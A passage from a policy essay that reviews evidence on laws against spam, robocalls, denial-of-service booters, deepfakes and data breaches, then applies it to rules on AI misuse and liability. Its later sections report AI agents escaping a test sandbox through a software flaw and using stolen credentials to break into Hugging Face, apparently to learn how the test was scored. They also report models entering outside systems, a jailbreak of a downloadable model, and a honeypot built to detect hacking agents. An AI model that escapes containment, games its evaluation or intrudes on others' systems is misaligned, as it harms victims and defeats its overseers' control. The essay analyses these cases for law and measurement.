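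| Booter seizures, May 2023 | Booters' own totals | Interrupted time series | No effect found | Between −9% and +9% | Weeks | Moderate |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act's House vote, with the closure of MrDeepfakes | Posts on three other sites | Synthetic control | No fall found; posts rose | +737 a week on one site | 23 weeks | Weak on cause |
| Caller ID signing: false numbers | Calls to a honeypot | None that isolates signing | Not measured | – | – | – |
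| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act: hacking | None from before the law | None | Not measured | – | – | – |
| State intimate-image laws | None by year | None | Not measured | – | – | – |
| State and South Korean deepfake laws | Police reports, where any exist | None | Not measured | – | – | – |
| Removal duties and bans on nudify tools | None published | None | Not measured | – | – | – |

Five of the 13 rows show a fall. Three of those five concern denial-of-service attacks, including the British adverts, which publicized an existing law. Most of the laws that rely on criminal penalties for individuals, such as those on hacking and intimate images, are in the "not measured" group, so the table is no evidence that such penalties fail.

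### Seven candidate features

Laws can work quickly on people who are easy to find and want to obey the law, and the Do Not Call registry is the clearest example. The same kind of company obeyed CAN-SPAM, but spam did not visibly fall. Senders who followed the rules accounted for at most a seventh of the unsolicited email in Grimes's samples, whereas law-abiding companies probably made a large share of the sales calls in 2003. The registry also required companies to stop calling listed numbers, while CAN-SPAM let them keep sending email if they followed its rules. Laws aimed at such people should therefore reduce a harm only when those people cause much of it and the law tells them to stop. Many people who share intimate images are also easy to find, but nobody measured the effect of the laws against it, so those laws are not evidence either way.

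The largest fall in the table, in car-warranty calls, coincided with pressure on gatekeepers. Phone companies also had a duty to sign calls, but illegal callers got theirs signed. A company that signs a call vouches for a caller who may be paying it, while under the warranty action companies had to stop carrying the calls. The order of 21 July 2022 covered every American phone company, so switching carriers would not have helped the callers. In contrast, when a provider cut off MrDeepfakes, other providers remained free to serve similar sites. By one company's count, though, most of the drop in warranty calls came before the July order.

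It is impossible to tell from these cases whether gatekeepers or technical controls made the difference, because gatekeepers ran the controls that worked. Email providers ran the spam filters, and phone companies blocked the warranty calls. Call signing is also a technical control, but it left the decision about each call to someone else, and it is the only one of the three without a clear result.

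Criminologists would expect the certainty of punishment to matter most, but these cases barely test it, because no law here made punishment likely for an ordinary offender. The warranty calls stopped even though the operators never paid their fine, so certain punishment wasn't necessary there. The evidence that certainty matters is indirect or covers only a short period. Months with more spam trials preceded months with less spam, and attacks fell 24% for three weeks after a British court sentenced a young man over the booter vDOS. South Korean police roughly quadrupled their daily arrests over deepfakes, but nobody counted the deepfakes, so we can't tell whether the arrests reduced them.

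Cooperation across borders has a better record. Joining the Budapest Convention was associated with fewer attacks overall, but not in the 12 countries that joined with reservations. The FBI worked with British and Dutch police on the booter seizures of December 2022, but attacks recovered in about six weeks. The warranty action needed little foreign help, even though the network included companies in Panama and Hungary, because its calls had to cross American phone networks. Cooperation probably matters most when offenders can reach victims without going through a domestic company.

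How hard it is to move elsewhere seems to be the best guide to how long an effect lasts. Half of the booters that returned after the December 2022 seizures did so within 19 hours. Spam took about four months to recover from the loss of McColo because the botnets' operators had to rebuild. Sellers of counterfeit software had to find a new bank after each complaint, and 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints led to no further sales. But payments are not always hard to replace. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on websites and creators who lost mainstream advertising or card payments and turned to fringe advertising networks or cryptocurrency. They also review studies of banned online communities, some of which found that a ban reduced activity and toxicity on the platform, while others found that members carried on elsewhere, often in less visible places.

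Whether a harm can be counted largely determines whether researchers can detect a law's effect, though it makes no difference to offenders. This is why the table has percentages for denial-of-service attacks but blanks for intimate images. Even with counts, an effect can go undetected. Kigerl's test on two million spam messages could have detected only a fall of about half or more.

### Age checks on pornography websites

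A pattern drawn from 13 cases might fit only those cases, so it is worth testing on other laws. Since 2023, 25 American states have required pornography websites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, blocked visitors from nearly all of those states instead of checking their ages. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, whose owner is based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

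*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records for about 550,000 American desktop and mobile users from the measurement company Comscore. Comscore's software runs on people's own devices, so it records their visits even when a VPN hides their location from websites. The researchers compared each state where a block began with states that had no block at the time, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it. This avoids mistakenly using places already under a law as the comparison group.

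Time on Pornhub fell by 54% in the second month. Anyone who studied only Pornhub would have reported that figure, but total time on adult websites fell by only 8%, because people found other ways in. For the 25 most popular sites, the researchers worked out what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent there before the blocks:

| What happened | Hours |
|---|---|
| Continued on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
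| Continued on sites that obeyed it, apparently through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from sites that obeyed to sites that did not | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The net fall is the share of the activity that passes through companies that obey the law, multiplied by the share of that activity that does not move elsewhere. Here that is one half times one fifth, or one tenth. A gatekeeper law can therefore fail by covering too little of the market or by leaving people an easy way around it, and these laws did both.

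The panel's software does not record private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most visits to these sites come from phones. Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time that people in blocked states still spent on sites that had restricted access, but some of that time could have been brief visits to the page announcing the block.

The more serious limitation is that the laws were meant to protect children, but the panel contains only adults. The indirect evidence on children is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, but computers in homes with children showed a bigger fall than those in homes without.

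### FOSTA and sex advertisements

FOSTA, a 2018 federal law, removed the legal immunity of websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Two days after Congress passed it on 21 March, the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its personals section. On 6 April the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements, and FOSTA became law five days later. Studies of what followed therefore measure the combined effects of the closures and the law.

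*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compared 153 cities by how many sex advertisements per resident the two sites had carried, since any effect of the closures should have been largest in the cities that relied on the sites most. For each advertisement that disappeared, an average of 0.4 appeared on other sites, reaching 0.73 by the seventh month. More than three quarters of the increase went to sites outside the United States. At least one site changed its registered address from the United States to Paris that March.

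The estimated changes in harm were small: 2.5% fewer trafficking cases, 5.7% more prostitution arrests, 1.6% fewer killings of women and 2.0% more rapes. None was statistically significant. Zeng and colleagues describe these results as precise estimates of no effect. That is fair for rape, where the standard error implies a range from about a 3% fall to an 8% rise, but not for trafficking, where the range includes a fall of a quarter and a rise of a quarter. The trafficking data also cover only cases that charities, police or journalists recorded.

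Certainty of punishment was low here too. According to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), federal prosecutors had used the new law only once, because it was new and older laws had worked well for them. GAO also found that many people who controlled such sites moved them overseas.

The closures fit the pattern, since the government shut the two dominant sites but moving to another site was easy and foreign sites were out of reach. Research on other illegal markets, which Zeng and colleagues review, suggests that enforcement works better when it covers more of the market. Blocking a few large piracy sites mostly moved people to other sites, while blocking many led some people to pay for legal copies. Closing one or two dark-web drug markets scattered the trade, but action against many sellers reduced it. Zeng and colleagues suggest having internet providers block foreign sites, though Pornhub's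 experience implies that VPNs would undo part of the benefit.

### Data-breach notification

Breach notification laws require organizations that lose people's personal information to tell those people, so they can freeze their credit or watch for fraud. California's law took effect in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states that adopted a law at different times, using reports to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, and found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. An earlier version estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a range from 1.7% to 9.8%.

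That is a large effect for a notification letter. Romanosky and colleagues describe it as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but their regression counts all reported identity theft. If breaches caused 35% of thefts, the highest share they cite, the laws would have had to prevent about 17% of those thefts to produce the overall fall. In a survey they cite, 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored breach notices, and after one breach fewer than 10% of 163,000 people accepted free credit monitoring. Companies might also have improved their security, but Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws reduced identity theft no more than weaker ones. The fall was clearest a year after a law took effect and was no longer statistically significant six months later.

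Notification could also make people more likely to report identity theft, which would hide some of the benefit. To check, the researchers counted newspaper mentions of identity theft in each state, and the result held.

Later studies had different results. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) also found a fall in identity theft between 2005 and 2010, but none from 2005 to 2019 as a whole. It found no fall in the number of breaches either. The finding on breaches is weaker than it looks, because the laws force companies to disclose breaches they would once have kept quiet.

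Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, built a synthetic control for each state with data up to 2020. Basic laws were associated with 5.6% fewer identity-theft reports, and rules requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well were associated with 9.6% fewer. Kesari's summary gives no margins of error, and the details depend on the method. Kesari linked deadlines for notifying people to 9.3% fewer reports, whereas an earlier regression study that Kesari discusses linked them to more. National companies may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so the laws could also have helped people in the comparison states, which would make the laws look weaker than they are.

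The laws probably reduced theft slightly, perhaps by around 5%, though they may have had no effect after the early years. They regulate companies that are easy to find and want to obey, but somebody else commits the theft. Legislators expected customers to punish careless companies by shopping elsewhere. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for this at 302 stores of one American retailer over the 20 weeks around its disclosure of a large breach, and found no evidence that revenue fell. Notifying regulators had a better result, perhaps because officials do more with the news than shoppers do, but Kesari's method can't show why a rule worked.

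### Few cases, and features that come together

The pattern rests on only eight rows of the table with a measured result, while seven features that a case either has or lacks can combine in 128 ways. Some apparent patterns would therefore arise by luck. If a feature makes no difference and each case has an even chance of having it, the chance that all five successful cases have it is 1 in 32. With seven such features, there is a 20% chance that at least one appears in all five.

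The features also occur together. The warranty action combined gatekeepers, call blocking, a government lawsuit and a single target network, so no one can say which of these was essential. In all three cases where denial-of-service attacks fell, sensors could count the attacks and many offenders were young and inexperienced, which may have made them easier to frighten than professionals.

Researchers study what they can count, so a table of published results probably overstates how often the law deals with countable harms. It may also overstate how often laws work, if studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

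Regulators and companies supplied much of the evidence on their own work. The FTC judged both CAN-SPAM and the Do Not Call registry a success, but outside researchers were much less impressed with CAN-SPAM. The counts of warranty calls came from three companies that sell call-blocking services. These companies are rivals and use different methods, yet they agree on the direction of the change, which makes a self-serving error less likely.

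### Did technology and prices drive everything?

A reader could accept every number in the table and still think the laws hardly mattered. On this reading, users saw less spam because filters improved, robocalls multiplied because internet calling made them nearly free, hacking grew with the number of computers, and deepfakes spread because the software became cheap and easy to use.

No law in the table produced a well-measured, lasting reduction in a whole category of harm. The Do Not Call registry comes closest, but the evidence for its effect relies on people's memories. Spam made up 45% of all email in the year Congress passed CAN-SPAM and about 45% in 2025, though its share was much higher in between. In 2025, scam and telemarketing robocalls reached their highest level since 2019, despite call signing, tracebacks and a record fine.

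Technology and prices are less convincing explanations for sudden changes that stop at a border or affect only one group of offenders. Time on Pornhub dropped only in the states where it was blocked, although adults in every state had the same internet and free websites. In July 2022, warranty robocalls collapsed while other scams continued, although all robocallers could use the same cheap calling services. After police seized the booter Webstresser, attacks fell by 24% in the United States and 29% in Germany but did not change significantly in Russia. Attacks in Britain stopped growing while the warning adverts ran, but attacks in the United States kept rising.

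Prices also depend partly on law. Trademark complaints could lead a bank to withhold more than $1 million from a seller of counterfeit goods, which raises the cost of sending spam. The FCC required phone companies to adopt call signing and allowed them to cut off the warranty traffic, so part of technology's apparent effect in the robocall figures began as a legal rule. Spam filters are the best counterexample, because they were improving in Canada and Finland too.

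The fairest test of the laws' effect on long-run totals would compare countries that got the same technology at about the same time but had different laws. Nobody appears to have done this for spam.

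## What the record means for rules on AI misuse

Current rules on AI misuse apply to the people who use AI, the companies that distribute what it produces, and the developers that build the models. The record of the older laws gives reason to expect that the rules will work differently for each group.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | Users | Not publishing intimate images, real or fake, without consent | May 2025 |
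| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Distributors | Removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2026 |
| California's AB 621 | Distributors | Hosts, payment companies and other suppliers must stop serving a "nudify" site after notice | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties on the most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Testing models for serious risks, reducing those risks, reporting serious incidents | August 2025 |
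| California's frontier-model law | Developers | Publishing a safety plan, reporting critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers | Publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents within 72 hours | Due January 2027 |

### Users

Most rules for people who use AI apply existing criminal laws to new tools. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases in which the offender used AI. The order should make punishment more likely, not more severe, but federal prosecutors bring so few hacking cases that even doubling them would leave the risk small for someone who hacks once.

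As with robocalls, many offenders are abroad. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to break into organizations. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* describes how Claude wrote attack code, harvested passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value with little human supervision. AI is making some of the skilled work of a break-in almost free, as email did for sending spam.

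The British warning adverts suggest that novices are a better target. An AI company could show a similar warning whenever it refuses a request, while the person is thinking about the act.

### Distributors

Removal duties and California's AB 621 rely on gatekeepers, and the car-warranty case suggests that this works best when offenders can't switch to another gatekeeper. AB 621 reaches suppliers that do business in California, but a nudify site can move to a foreign host within hours, as booter sites did after the police seized their domains. The law is probably stronger where it applies to payment companies. Sellers of counterfeit software struggled to find new banks, though a site that accepts cryptocurrency needs a bank less.

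### Developers

The three developer laws target companies that train the largest models. California's covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and its fuller duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack on its own. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with those duties. New York's law allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

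None of these laws lists the requests a model must refuse. California's law mostly requires a company to follow the plan it wrote for itself, which creates the same kind of conflict of interest that weakened call signing. A developer could also fully comply while misuse grew, as honest marketers complied with CAN-SPAM while spam grew.

In other respects, developers look like the best gatekeepers in this record. America has more than 7,300 phone companies, but only a handful of developers have the most capable models. They have assets and addresses. They also see each request before the model acts on it, so they can refuse it or close the account even if the user is beyond the reach of any court.

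In April 2026 Anthropic went further, judging its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release and giving it only to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Also in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

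No law required any of this, and nobody has measured whether it prevented attacks. Its benefit depends on how long rivals take to catch up. If a comparable model became available elsewhere six months later, the limit would have allowed about six months for repairs, somewhat longer than spammers took to recover from the loss of McColo.

### Downloadable models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer then can't see requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, and users can strip out its safety training. Senators and witnesses at a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 discussed how hard such models are to supervise, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The report also says that the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3,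 a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information on cyberattacks and biological weapons. People trick closed models too, so that test alone doesn't show that downloadable ones are worse, but the developer of a closed model can fix it for every user at once.

The age-check study gives a way to estimate the effect of this gap. Suppose 80% of people who want AI's help with hacking would use a closed service, and the developers refuse all of them. AI-assisted hacking would fall by 80% if none of them switched to a downloadable model, and by 40% if half did. The best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, so refusal should work better against attacks that need the newest abilities than against fake nudes, which older software makes well enough.

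### When an agent chooses the target

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block attacks switched off. The AI agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that they found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. Then they used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the agents had reasoned that the site might hold the answers to their test. The independent evaluator METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

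Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. Nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target. In earlier AI hacking cases, an adversary had told the AI to break in and had stayed involved to some degree, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The lack of authorization is easy to show here, because Hugging Face had not given the agents access and they used stolen credentials to get past a closed gate, in the Supreme Court's sense.

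It is harder to say who did the accessing. On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court considered a related question in a dispute over Perplexity's assistant, which shops on Amazon for its users. The court said the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In OpenAI's test, the company was running its own tool with no outside user, so by the same reasoning OpenAI seems to have done the accessing. But the judges limited their ruling to the facts of that case, and the law firm ZwillGen adds that they left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a site.

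Intent is the main obstacle to prosecution. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the Act as it stands for these cases. The case against Anthropic would be weaker still. Its models entered the systems of three organizations during tests because a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that some of the prompts had told the models that everything around them was simulated, so a human tester given the same instructions would not have known that the targets were real.

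Cohen and colleagues, who advise companies on criminal liability, think recklessness could fill the gap. One of the Act's offences covers recklessly causing damage, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards in a system with an outside connection. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues, more convincingly, that recklessness in that offence applies only to the damage and that the access must still be intentional.

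The precedent that Cohen and colleagues cite has the same limit. In 1988 Robert Morris released a self-copying program that crashed computers across the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 although he had not meant to cause damage, but he had meant the program to enter other people's computers. His case would fit a company that sent an agent to break into a computer and caused more harm than it intended.

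Repeated incidents might eventually prove knowledge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company to suffer such an escape can say it didn't know. OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. How much that proves depends on what the law requires the company to have known. If 80 escapes came from 80,000 tests (an invented number), the chance of an escape in any one test was 1 in 1,000. The staff who started a given test could reasonably have expected no break-in, but the company as a whole should have expected about 80 across all its tests.

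In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would avoid this problem. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause damage. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that a separate House proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers.

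On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI under the state's existing unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, neither of which requires proof that anyone at the company meant to attack Hugging Face. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

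The court has not ruled yet. Whatever it decides, OpenAI is more like Lingo, the phone company that paid over the fake Biden calls, than the warranty robocallers who ignored a $300 million fine, because OpenAI can't disappear and needs regulators' goodwill.

### What to count from now on

The July break-in did not have to appear in any public count. California requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but not of incidents in the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running, according to KQED. Reports go to the governor's Office of Emergency Services, which is due to publish anonymous summaries from 2027. EU and New York reports will also go to officials. Of the major developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes by late July 2026, but others may have had escapes they didn't disclose.

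California's reports also started on the same day as its safety rules, so they provide no baseline. Regulators could still construct one from the records AI companies keep of their tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its old transcripts and found its three incidents. A regulator could require every large developer to do the same search for the year before a rule began.

It would need the number of tests as well as the number of escapes. If a company had 80 escapes in 80,000 tests one year and 100 in 200,000 the next, escapes would have risen by a quarter, but the rate per test would have halved.

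Staggered start dates will help less in measuring the effects of AI laws than they did with data-breach laws. New York's law begins a year after California's, but the same few companies fall under both, and a model made safer for California is also safer in New York. It would be better to compare models just above and just below a law's size threshold, using the same tests on both. Rules for distributors are easier to compare across places, because a country can block a site for its own residents.

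Honeypots can count attacks that no company reports. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov set up a decoy server containing hidden instructions that an AI agent would tend to follow and an ordinary script would ignore. Over a few weeks, it recorded about 800,000 hacking attempts, of which 6 seemed to come from AI agents. That is a useful early baseline, but newer agents may be better at ignoring the hidden instructions, so a later fall in the count could mean only that agents had become harder to detect.

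Victim surveys would have to ask about total harm in the past twelve months, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. The Crime Survey for England and Wales already does this for hacking and viruses. But surveys can't count break-ins that victims don't know about, and two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor show what kinds of misuse occur, but they draw heavily on news coverage, so a rise in their totals may only mean that journalists have become more interested.

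### Are early rules worth having?

Supporters of early rules can point to laws that proved useful years after they passed, such as New York's 2023 deepfake ban and the Budapest Convention, which both helped the authorities act against deepfake websites in 2026. Companies can also abandon their own promises more easily than they can escape a law. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models crossed certain danger lines. This argument is weaker for California's law, which lets a company rewrite its own safety plan as long as it publishes the change and the reasons.

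Critics reply that weakly enforced rules burden only the people who obey them. The age-check laws, for example, sent some of Pornhub's audience to rivals that did not comply. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed an earlier California bill on AI models, writing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

Which side is right depends on how much of the harm passes through companies that obey the rules. In July 2026 the harm came directly from a leading developer, so a rule on how such companies test their models would have applied to the company responsible. The same rule would not stop someone who runs a stripped-down model at home.

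The burden a rule imposes matters too. A reporting duty costs a company worth billions very little, and it produces the counts that both sides lack. A ban on downloadable models would close the larger gap but impose a much heavier burden. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to impose one, arguing that open models strengthen defenders and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks such models are more likely to do the opposite. Nobody has measured how much attackers and defenders each gain from them.
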